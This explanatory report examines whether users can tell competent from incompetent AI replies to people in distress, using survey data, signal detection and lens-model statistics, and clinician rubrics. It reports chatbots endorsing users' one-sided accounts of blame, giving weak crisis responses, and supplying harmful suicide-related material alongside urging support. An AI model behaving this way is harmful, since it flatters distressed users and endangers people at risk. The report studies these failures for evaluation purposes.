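# Whether users can tell competent from incompetent AI responses in emotionally sensitive settings

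## What it means to judge an AI's emotional support

Most current AI chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and builds a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers then train the model further to produce replies that score well, often on a measure of people's preferences. Many people now write to chatbots about grief, quarrels, anxiety or thoughts of suicide. In these emotionally sensitive settings, where the user is distressed or asking about something painful, usually nobody else reads the reply, so the user has to judge whether it is any good.

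Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot nine days after her father's funeral. Her sister hasn't answered three of her messages. "She thinks I should have got him to hospital sooner," the woman writes. "I've lost her as well." The chatbot might reply, "I'm so sorry. You've just buried your father, and you shouldn't have to go through this alone. It's cruel of your sister to punish you for something that wasn't your fault. You deserve people who stand by you." Or it might reply, "I'm so sorry. You've just buried your father, and three unanswered messages must feel like a second loss. She may blame you, or she may be barely coping herself. Has she said anything to you about the hospital?"

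The two replies are equally kind and about equally long, but they treat the woman's guess about her sister differently. The reply that calls the sister cruel presents the guess as fact and adds a judgment of the sister's character, while the reply that ends with a question leaves it as a guess. Researchers call the first kind of agreement endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame, as distinct from acknowledging how the user feels. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) built a set of experiments around this contrast in *What Users Cannot See*. They add that endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly. It goes wrong when it treats an uncertain interpretation as settled.

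The woman can see the reply's tone, length and fluency, and how sure it sounds. She cannot see what else the chatbot could have written, so she may not notice that the word "cruel" was a choice. She also cannot see what a clinician would have written, or how other people fared after similar advice. She has an advantage over any outside judge because she has known her sister for decades, while the chatbot has only a few sentences to go on. If her sister said something bitter at the funeral, she would know that when judging the reply, unlike an expert rating the exchange. But she may not be able to use that knowledge at one in the morning.

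### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30 it was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. At almost the same time, 16% of US adults told the health policy organisation KFF (2026) that they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, also a survey of US adults, put the share at 24%. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for "emotional purposes" within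 a year, though only 4% did so daily.

The estimates range from 10% to 33%, probably in large part because some surveys ask about emotional support, others about mental health advice and others about emotional purposes. Some surveys also count only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half did. Many of the people who most often judge such replies are therefore in a bad state when they do so.

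The best recent figure for adolescents comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media (2026), an advocacy group, found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI.

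### Four questions that studies run together

A headline that people "can't tell" good AI support from bad may rest on any of several quite different experiments. At least four questions are in play:

1. Can people tell whether a human or a machine wrote a response?
2. Which of several responses do they prefer?
3. Do they notice when a response is poor?
4. Do they act on it?

Readers recognise a machine's writing by its style, such as its phrasing, its regular paragraphs and perhaps its even tone. These features don't show whether a reply is good. A loyal friend could easily have written the reply that calls the sister cruel, and the same chatbot could have produced both replies in the example. If it had, a reader who could identify machine writing perfectly would mark both as AI and be no closer to knowing which one to trust.

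Preference is closer to quality, but people don't always prefer the better reply, or prefer it because it is better. The woman might see that a reply is one-sided and want it anyway, because tonight she wants somebody on her side. Or she might prefer the better reply for an unrelated reason, such as its length. People can also have a preference when every option is bad. If an experimenter shows them two unsafe replies and asks which they like more, they will choose one, and the result will look like any other preference.

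In this report, a response is competent if trained professionals would judge it safe, accurate and suited to the person's situation, whether or not it is pleasant to read. Although professionals do not always agree, researchers can use this standard to count how many incompetent responses people notice and how many competent ones they wrongly fault.

Acting on a reply is different from believing it. Someone may follow a reply they doubt because they have no better advice, or believe one completely and forget it by morning. Even if the woman stops writing to her sister, as the reply suggested, she may have been about to stop anyway. Measuring the advice's effect requires knowing what she would have done without it, and a study that only asks people for ratings cannot show this.

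In Chi and colleagues' experiment with untrained readers, some of these measures gave different results for the same people. They recruited 94 US adults online and showed each of them a real Reddit post in which the writer was venting or asking for advice. Each participant also read three responses to the post, all from GPT-5.6. The model was told to write one as a close friend and another as a licensed therapist, and was given no role for the third. Across the roughly 9,000 responses the team generated this way, the friend role produced more endorsement than no role, and the therapist role produced less.

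Participants guessed the role correctly 48% of the time, against 33% by chance, so they noticed some differences in manner. Yet they rated the friend and therapist responses as equally helpful, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. When Chi and colleagues asked them directly about particular behaviours in the responses, the majority of raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 75%. The participants were also reading about a stranger's trouble and had nothing to decide or act on. Still, a study's conclusion about whether people can see the difference between these responses would depend on whether it measured only role guesses, which were better than chance, or only helpfulness ratings, which were nearly equal.

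Opinion and behaviour can also differ. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, although this is the age group that uses chatbots for emotional support the most. The sceptics and the users may be different young people, but the figures are still a reason not to assume that a population wary of chatbots will avoid them.

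### Trust, reliance and warmth

Trust here means a person's expectation that a response is sound, and reliance means acting on that response. Overreliance is acting on a response that is wrong. The opposite error, ignoring a response that is right, gets less attention. In emotional matters, reliance can be hard to observe because the act may be only a change of mind. If a reply leads a user to think of her sister as cruel, she has relied on it, whatever she does next.

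Ideally, users would have calibrated trust, meaning they trust good responses more than bad ones. This differs from moderate trust. Suppose a chatbot gives ten replies, seven sound and three poor. One user follows seven of them, chosen more or less by mood. On average, that user will follow about five sound replies and two poor ones. Another user follows only the seven sound ones. In a survey, both would report the same level of trust, although only the second can tell good replies from poor ones.

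Most survey figures on trust therefore don't show whether that trust is well calibrated. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 38% of their respondents trust LLMs for advice on personal relationships. That could be too high or too low, depending on how good the advice is. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. The figure could be this high because the advice was uniformly good, or because its quality varied and users could not tell the difference.

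Users' own confidence is not much of a guide either. KFF researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* said that most people who get health information from AI or social media feel able to tell true information from false. They suggested that this might be why few check the information with a doctor or another source. The poll measured this confidence but did not test whether it was justified.

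The other distinction used throughout this report is between warmth and competence. Social psychologists treat these as two basic dimensions on which people judge each other: whether someone means well and whether they are able to help. Warmth here means a friendly, caring or empathic style, regardless of what the response advises. Between people, warmth carries some information because a thoughtful message takes time and attention to write. But an LLM can add caring sentences to unsound advice as easily as to sound advice.

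Chi and colleagues' data suggest that how soothing a response is has almost no relation to how far it endorses the user's account of the facts. Across 8,930 responses, the correlation between the two was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Warmth is part of good emotional support, though, and a correct but cold answer to a bereaved person is a bad one. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, 2025) proposed criteria for mental health chatbots that include "empathetic inquiry" alongside safety and a basis in evidence. Users come partly for comfort, so warmth is harder to set aside here than in, say, tax advice. It can also leave a strong impression. Among the children in the Common Sense Media survey who had discussed their feelings with an AI, a quarter said that it sometimes understands them better than most people do.

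### Why the user often cannot check afterwards

With many products, buyers can correct a poor first judgement later. Economists distinguish goods by when the buyer can assess them. A buyer can inspect a coat before paying for it, but can judge a restaurant meal only after eating it. With what economists call credence goods, the buyer often cannot judge the quality even afterwards. The usual examples are car repairs and some medical treatment. After a repair the car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether the old part really needed replacing.

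Emotional advice is much the same, and in one respect worse, because even its result is hard to identify. Suppose the woman takes the reply about her cruel sister seriously and stops writing, and a year later the two are still not speaking. The reply may have caused this, but the sister may also have been angry all along, or the two may have fallen out over the inheritance. Now suppose the woman feels much better after three months. Grief often eases with time, and she may credit the chatbot for a recovery that would have come anyway. She didn't try the other reply in either case, so she has nothing to compare with.

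A user can quickly tell whether she feels better that night, but this is a weak signal of whether the support was good. *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, a report by the US suicide-prevention charity The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health, found that short-term relief after using AI was common among young people but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time.

Researchers have the same difficulty even with far more data. In a separate survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, the foundation found that those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that researchers cannot tell from the data whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students turn to AI. A single user has no comparison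 group, so this is even harder for them to work out.

The analogy has limits. Users can easily check some parts of a reply, such as whether a helpline number works or a breathing exercise calms them down. Also, in the textbook case the seller knows the truth and may exploit the buyer's ignorance, as when a mechanic charges for a needless repair, whereas a chatbot's developer may not know whether a particular reply was good. Older chatbots used fixed rules to select from prewritten replies, as Parks explains, so somebody at the company had at least read each reply in advance. An LLM composes a new reply to each message, and often there is no single right answer to score it against.

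Buyers of other credence goods rely on outside help, such as licensing, professional liability, reputation and second opinions. Parks argued in 2025 that little of this existed for chatbots offering general mental health support. Regulators did not govern claims about these chatbots, and consumers had no agreed standard to consult. Parks and the other contributors worked for a company that sells such a chatbot, so they had a stake in what a standard would require. Reputation is a poor substitute because user ratings come from people who had the same difficulty judging the support.

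A second opinion would help more, if the user had someone to ask. In a survey for its report with Surgo Health, The Jed Foundation found that 65% of the young people who used generative AI for their mental health did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 63.3% of the young chatbot users had told nobody they were asking a chatbot for advice.

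## How the ability to judge is measured

Users can rarely check an AI's emotional advice, but researchers can test how well untrained readers judge it by comparing them with trained professionals. The professionals mark which responses in a set have some feature, such as endorsement, and the researchers count how often the readers mark the same ones. Different ways of counting can lead to quite different conclusions about the same readers' ability.

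### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a response contains endorsement, a reader can notice it (a hit) or overlook it (a miss). When it contains none, the reader can say so (a correct rejection) or wrongly report endorsement (a false alarm). These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study simple perceptual decisions. *Beyond detection rate* applies them to lapses in sustained attention, but they suit any yes-or-no judgement with a right answer.

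Sensitivity is the share of responses with a given feature, such as one-sidedness, in which the reader notices it. Specificity is the share of responses without the feature that the reader correctly judges to lack it, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. Measuring the ability to judge requires both sensitivity and specificity, because a reader who calls every response one-sided has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

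In Chi and colleagues' study, the majority vote of about three lay raters per response caught 86% of the soothing and 60% of the endorsement. The raters may have been readier to say yes to soothing, rather than better at recognizing it. When both trained annotators had found no soothing, the lay majority still reported it in 41% of cases, compared with 14% for endorsement.

### Separating discrimination from response bias

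Signal detection theory divides the judgement into two parts, an impression and a threshold. Each response gives the reader an impression of, for example, how strongly it sides with the user. Responses that contain endorsement leave stronger impressions on average, but some responses without it leave stronger impressions than some with it. The reader reports endorsement whenever the impression is stronger than their threshold.

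How far apart the two groups lie is the reader's discrimination, written *d′* ("dee-prime"). Where the reader puts the threshold is the response bias, written *c*. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

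The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the reader cannot tell the two groups apart. A positive *c* means a strict threshold, where the reader needs a strong impression before saying yes, and a negative *c* means a lenient threshold.

For endorsement, the hit rate of 0.60 gives a *z* of 0.25 and the false-alarm rate of 0.14 gives a *z* of −1.08. The difference between them is 1.33, and the negative of half their sum is 0.41. The table shows the same calculations for soothing and for reframing (offering the user another way to see the situation).

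| Behaviour | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| Soothing | 0.86 | 0.59 | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| Reframing | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 |

The first two columns are Chi and colleagues' published rates. The last two are recalculated from those rates and are not results from their paper. By this calculation, the lay raters were about equally good at telling whether each of the three behaviours was present. They missed more endorsement because they set a stricter threshold for calling it present. If they had been as ready to report endorsement as soothing, they would have caught about 86% of it, but would also have reported it in about 40% of the responses that had none.

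Telling people to be more suspicious lowers their threshold for judging a response incompetent, so they catch more incompetent responses but also wrongly flag more competent ones. Better discrimination between the two would let them catch more without increasing false alarms.

The recalculated *d′* for endorsement is uncertain because its hit rate comes from only 30 instances. Across the plausible range of that hit rate, with the false-alarm rate held fixed, *d′* could be anything from about 0.9 to 1.75, so the three values may be nearly equal by chance. The finding of a strict threshold is somewhat more secure, because *c* stays positive across the whole range. The formulas also assume that impressions vary equally in both groups, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test this.

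Both rates exclude the cases on which the two annotators disagreed. Those were presumably the hard ones, so lay raters would probably do worse on a full set of responses. A majority vote also overstates how well one person judges, and a user at home judges alone. If each response had exactly three equally skilled raters who erred independently, these rates for endorsement would imply that one person catches about 57% and wrongly flags about 24%, for a *d′* of roughly 0.9. Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same responses, so the gap between the majority and the individual is probably smaller than that.

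Locke and Robinson show why the distinction matters for people in distress. They reanalysed an experiment in which volunteers identified high and low tones and earned four times as much for a correct "high" as for a correct "low". Volunteers with anxiety or low mood discriminated the tones about as well as the others (*d′* of 3.5 and 3.6), but were less ready to answer "high", even though the rewards favoured it. Researchers who counted only correct "high" answers could have mistaken this reluctance for poor hearing. Judging tones is very different from judging chatbot replies, but the same confusion could arise in any study that compares distressed users with calm ones and reports only how many bad replies each group caught.

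### What base rates do

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader tells flawed replies from sound ones. But a user wants to know how likely a reply that looks wrong is to be wrong, which also depends on the base rate, or how common the flaw is.

If 30% of 1,000 responses had a flaw that readers detected at the same rates as endorsement, readers would flag 180 of the 300 flawed responses and 98 of the 700 sound ones. About 65% of the flagged responses would have the flaw, as would about 17% of the unflagged ones. A 30% share is realistic for endorsement itself, since each of the three kinds that Chi and colleagues coded appeared in 19% to 40% of responses, though not all of that endorsement was misplaced.

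Now suppose that only 1% of 1,000 responses have the flaw. Readers would flag 6 of the 10 flawed responses, along with about 139 of the 990 sound ones. Only about 4% of the flagged responses would have the flaw, even though the readers are as good at detecting it as before.

The base rate also affects where a sensible reader would put the threshold. Following Locke and Robinson, and counting only the costs of errors, the best threshold is

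$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{share without the flaw}}{\text{share with it}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If 30% of responses contain a flaw and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best *c* for these readers is about 0.64, which is stricter than the 0.41 they used. Their threshold would be ideal if a miss were about a third worse than a false alarm. So a low detection rate does not by itself show that people are judging carelessly. If only 1% of responses contain a flaw and the two errors are equally bad, the best policy is to almost never flag a response. But if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be when the user is suicidal, the rarity of the flaw and the harm of missing it nearly cancel out, and the best threshold is close to neutral.

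Overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, hides these differences. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), two addiction psychiatrists judged whether a human or an AI had written the therapist's part in 288 counselling transcripts, knowing that two-thirds involved an AI. They identified the AI's work with 56% accuracy, while answering "AI" every time would have been right for 67% of all transcripts. They said "AI" for 57.3% of the transcripts from one of the two models and 50.5% of the human transcripts, which gives a *d′* of 0.17, so they could hardly tell the two apart. However, the study tested whether they could recognise the author, not whether they could recognise good counselling.

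### Agreement among raters

Many studies have no answer key and report only how much raters agree. Agreement also matters in studies that have a key, because experts who disagree with each other cannot supply a reliable one.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree on categories beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of responses. If each flags half of the responses, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.80. If each flags a tenth, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is 0.44. When ratings form a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Weighted kappa becomes unstable when a behaviour is rare, so Chi and colleagues had raters record first whether a behaviour was present and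 only then how strong it was.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters and random error. Jha and colleagues use the common labels of "poor" for values below 0.5 and "excellent" for values above 0.9. For single lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study, the ICC was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsement. Differences between the responses therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in individual endorsement ratings, and the rest came from differences between raters and random error.

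That result is compatible with a *d′* that was about the same for both behaviours, because the two statistics measure different things. The ICC is based on individual ratings of strength as well as presence, and it falls when the responses in a set are very similar. The *d′* is based on majority votes on presence alone, in cases where both experts agreed. Lay people could therefore be moderately good at judging clear cases as a group and still be nearly useless as individual judges of the rest.

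Disagreement among experts limits how well lay raters can appear to do. Even a reader who rates every response correctly will sometimes disagree with an expert who makes errors. Under the usual assumptions, her correlation with that expert can be no higher than the square root of the expert's reliability. If that reliability is 0.40, about the level at which Chi and colleagues' annotators agreed on endorsement, a perfect reader would reach a correlation of only 0.63. Averaging the ratings of two such experts raises the limit to about 0.76.

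Averaging can also mislead in the other direction, by favouring lay raters. The average lay rating of endorsement agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41, almost exactly as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This doesn't show that lay people are as good as experts, because averages contain less random error than single ratings.

Researchers often call agreement moderate at a kappa of 0.40 to 0.60 and substantial above that, but *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels are arbitrary. The paper instead uses the agreement among three experts as the benchmark, separately for each of 21 questions about supportive conversations. This helps to settle whether lay raters do badly only because the questions are vague. If so, crowdworkers should agree with experts most on the questions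 where experts agree most with one another. But across the questions, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement was only 0.17, compared with 0.67 when an LLM was the judge instead of crowdworkers.

### Visible cues and the lens model

Users might miss a poor response because it has no visible signs of the flaw, or because they attend to the wrong signs. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how people use cues to infer what they cannot observe, as if looking through a lens. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who estimates a skyscraper's height from its number of floors and the buildings around it. A chatbot user likewise infers a response's competence from cues such as its length, tone and confidence.

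A cue's validity is how closely it tracks the truth, and its utilisation is how much weight the person gives it. To measure them, researchers fit two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the true quality of each response and the other predicts the reader's judgement of it. The lens model equation then breaks down the reader's accuracy:

$$r_a = (R_e \times G \times R_s) + C \times \sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

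Here $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_s$ is how consistently the reader uses them. $G$ is how closely the two regressions' predictions match, so it is high when the reader gives each cue about the weight it has in predicting the truth. The second half of the equation covers whatever the regressions leave out. If a reader spots a subtle contradiction that the researchers did not code, the effect appears in $C$.

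Suppose the second half is zero and a study finds an achievement of only 0.22. The cues could hardly track quality ($R_e$ = 0.3), although readers weight them well ($G$ = 0.9) and fairly consistently ($R_s$ = 0.8). Equally, the cues could be good ($R_e$ = 0.8) and readers consistent ($R_s$ = 0.9), but with badly chosen weights ($G$ = 0.3). The three values multiply to about 0.22 in both cases. Teaching people what to look for could help a lot if they weight the cues badly. If the cues are poor, it could do almost nothing, and users would need information that is not in the reply, such as a second opinion.

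An achievement of 0.22 is plausible. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, pooled 31 studies and found an average of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for unreliable measurement and similar problems. The average was lowest in psychology, at 0.22; the tasks there included predicting violence and judging rapport between two people. Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which judges learned whether they had been right, because people seldom do in daily life. Chatbot users also seldom learn whether their judgments were right.

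Feedback makes a large difference to how people judge. In the experiments that Scholten and colleagues review, people tend to go by the most noticeable cue at first. As they hear the right answer after each guess, they gradually learn to weight each cue by how well it predicts the right answer. A user who never learns which replies were good may therefore keep judging by what stands out.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found a clear case of bad weighting when it applied the lens equation to language models that judged whether reviews were truthful. For most of the models given further training after the initial stage, $G$ was negative, as low as −0.61, so they tended to weight the cues in the wrong direction. They judged long, detailed reviews to be truthful, though length and detail had almost no relation to the truth (a correlation of 0.03), and they ignored the best single cue, first-person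 pronouns (−0.33). Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states weighted the cues correctly, so those states contained the information, but the models didn't use it in their answers. This doesn't establish whether people make the same mistake with emotional support, but the same method would show it.

Researchers so far know more about which cues people use to judge responses (utilisation) than about whether those cues track quality (validity). In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed how 1,396 people rated 29,347 AI responses. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities participants had said they valued, such as being factual. When participants explained their choices, their reasons reflected the qualities they perceived more than the measurable features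 of the text. Ratings are therefore a better guide to which cues users rely on than users' own accounts. However, the dataset has no expert judgement of each response, so it cannot show whether longer answers deserved their higher ratings. The conversations were also not mainly about distress.

Fitting the model by regression requires many judgements from each person, and Chen and colleagues found that a median of six conversations was too few to estimate individual weights well. The standard equation also assumes that people apply the same weights every time, but they may rely on tone in one reply and on length in the next. It suits ratings on a scale better than yes-or-no verdicts. For verdicts, researchers can use logistic regression instead, as *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* did for nurses deciding whether a patient was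 at risk.

### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

All these statistics need some record of what the reader judged. A helpfulness rating is the easiest to collect, but "helpful" can mean comforting, useful, well written or correct, so raters may not be judging the quality the researcher had in mind. An average can also hide good judgement. If half the raters mark a one-sided reply down for its bias and the other half mark it up for its loyalty, the reply gets a middling score, as it might if nobody had noticed that it was one-sided. Asking about the behaviour itself is better, but the question prompts people to look for it, so the resulting detection rates are probably higher than they would be for unprompted users.

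Asking people what they intend to do comes closer to measuring reliance than asking them to rate helpfulness. A researcher might ask, "Would you follow this advice?" and compare the answers for sound and unsound replies. Unlike a rating, this question makes people consider a consequence. But they are only predicting their own behaviour and don't have to act on their answer. Chen and colleagues note that stated attitudes diverge from behaviour in many domains, including privacy.

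Behaviour is the hardest measure to collect and the most relevant. As with ratings, researchers can compare the share of sound advice that people follow with the share of unsound advice they follow. A user who chooses by mood which replies to follow would have a *d′* of about zero. Since people may also act for reasons unrelated to the reply, researchers need to assign replies at random to isolate the reply's effect.

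Users' ratings of a chatbot can fail to reflect how it affects them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people to be more physically active. Users struggled to tell the levels of empathy apart, and some rated the deliberately unempathic version as the most empathic. A language model's scores for 237 of the conversations confirmed that this version expressed less empathy. Users still benefited from more empathy. If a good feature can help people who do not notice it, a bad one might also harm people who do not notice it, and neither effect would show up in their ratings.

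### Bystanders and people with a problem of their own

In most experiments, lay raters read a stranger's problem and a reply to it. This design allows many people to rate the same reply, so researchers can calculate how much the raters agree. It also allows researchers to include bad replies without giving them to anyone who needs help.

But a bystander may misread the person the reply is meant for. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotion labels other people gave to social media posts with the writers' own. Agreement was low to fair, with kappas between 0 and 0.45. On average across the emotions, human readers from the writer's own group identified 29% of what the writers reported, and readers from outside it identified 24%. Someone who misses a writer's guilt can hardly judge whether a reply deals with it well.

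*Online vs Offline* (2024) found a similar gap for chatbots designed to be empathic. Outsiders' ratings did not reflect the experience of the people who had used the chatbots, and the outsiders agreed poorly with one another. The study concludes that developers should prioritize users' own ratings. That makes sense for learning how a conversation felt, but it doesn't show that users are better judges of competence, because the study took their experience as the standard and did not test it against a professional's view.

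Studies of bystanders could overestimate or underestimate how well users can judge a reply. A bystander is calm, has no stake in the answer and may be quicker to see that a reply takes sides, but a user knows the situation and may spot a false assumption at once. Without a direct comparison of the two groups, researchers have no sound way to adjust bystander results to fit people in distress.

Researchers can compare users' judgments with those of bystanders and clinicians by having people write about a real problem of their own, then having all three groups judge the same replies. Only one person has the problem each reply addresses, so researchers can't measure how well users agree with each other about a reply. If a user rejects a reply that the clinicians approve, she may have misjudged it, or she may know something they don't. Ethics committees are also unlikely to let researchers give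 a dangerous reply to someone in crisis to see whether they notice.

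## What experts count as a competent response, and where they disagree

To test whether users can spot a bad reply, researchers need clinicians to judge which replies are bad. Clinicians largely agree on what good support involves, but they agree much less on whether a particular reply provides it.

### What clinicians look for

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, had 17 licensed therapists respond by text to two scripted cases. One user was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. The other had depression and social anxiety and later mentioned suicide. In May 2024, the researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots. On average, the therapists wrote 393 words and the chatbots wrote 1,415. The therapists asked for more detail more often (6.6 times, against 3.4), while the chatbots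 made more suggestions (7.4, against 3.0) and offered more reassurance (1.6 times, against 0.2).

Most of the therapists saw therapy as asking questions rather than giving advice, since advice that ignores someone's circumstances can easily be wrong. In the girlfriend case, the chatbot Pi wrote that she had reacted with "anger and threats" and that the user deserved someone respectful. One therapist thought this was unfair to the girlfriend without more information. The reply about the cruel sister has the same fault. However, the scripted user sent the same next message whatever anyone asked, so the study could not show that asking questions leads to better advice.

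Once the user mentioned suicide, the therapists would stop exploring, tell the person to call an emergency number or go to hospital, and make sure they did. The chatbots did roughly the reverse, giving firm advice about the family quarrel and becoming tentative in the emergency. Only three of the seven offered a specific number to call. Because gentle questions suit a quarrel but are not enough in an emergency, a reader can't judge a reply by its manner alone.

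VERA-MH is one detailed rubric for how chatbots should respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated conversations. Under this rubric, a chatbot should notice signs of risk, ask directly about suicidal thoughts or safety, guide the person to human help, keep the conversation supportive and respect the limits of an AI. Clinicians rate each of these as best practice, as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, or as potentially harmful. A single harmful behaviour is enough for the worst rating, for example discouraging someone from seeking human help or validating their despair so fully that it deepens.

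Other conditions call for other kinds of restraint. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) lists harms that include colluding with delusions, reinforcing hopelessness and reinforcing obsessive behaviour. A kind reply can do any of these. If someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps asking whether the door is locked, each reassurance brings relief, which makes them more likely to ask again.

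Clinicians also mark replies down for being cold or useless. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling site. Each question had one answer from a licensed therapist and three from AI models, and the raters did not know that any came from an AI. On a five-point scale of overall quality, Llama 3.3 averaged 4.29, GPT-4 3.28, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.26 and the therapists 2.60. The therapists' answers were public posts, so they are weak evidence of how those therapists treat patients.

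The professionals explained their low ratings, and Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the explanations. The most common complaint about both Llama (67% of its low-rated answers) and the therapists (47%) was that they generalised or made assumptions without enough context. The professionals most often criticised GPT-4 for unclear or unusable advice, and Gemini for a lack of empathy.

### An answer key for suicidal statements

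Researchers could test this kind of judgement against expert ratings long before chatbots. The revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2) consists of 24 remarks by a patient, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. In one example, the patient doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die. One clinician says that the patient sounds isolated, and the other asks why the patient thinks no one cares. Test-takers rate each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). Their score is their total distance from the ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

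Health professionals' scores on this test vary widely. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) collected earlier results. American counsellors with master's degrees scored 54.7 before a course in suicide intervention and 41.0 after it. American school staff scored 52.9 before any such course, Italian psychiatrists 55.7 and Italian general practitioners 91.1. Translation and national differences in practice may explain part of the spread, but a clinical qualification doesn't guarantee that someone will agree with the panel about what to say.

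McBain and colleagues gave the same test to three AI models in July 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than any of the human groups. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5. All three ranked the replies much as the experts did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.96, but rated them 0.6 to 0.9 points too high on average. In signal detection terms, they discriminated well but had a lenient threshold. The test measures only how well a model judges replies, so a model that does well on it may still write poor ones.

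### How often current chatbots fall short

Recent chatbots were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions in an August 2026 evaluation described in Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Most of the recent models were still too willing to help with tasks such as suicide-related creative writing when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, models urged the user to seek support but supplied the harmful material in the same reply.

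Clinicians also expect a chatbot to offer practical help and de-escalate, and models do worse at this than at avoiding harmful content. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and decided on a list of weighted criteria for the reply. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content, 70.3% of those on practical help, such as naming a crisis service, and 46.0% of those on de-escalation.

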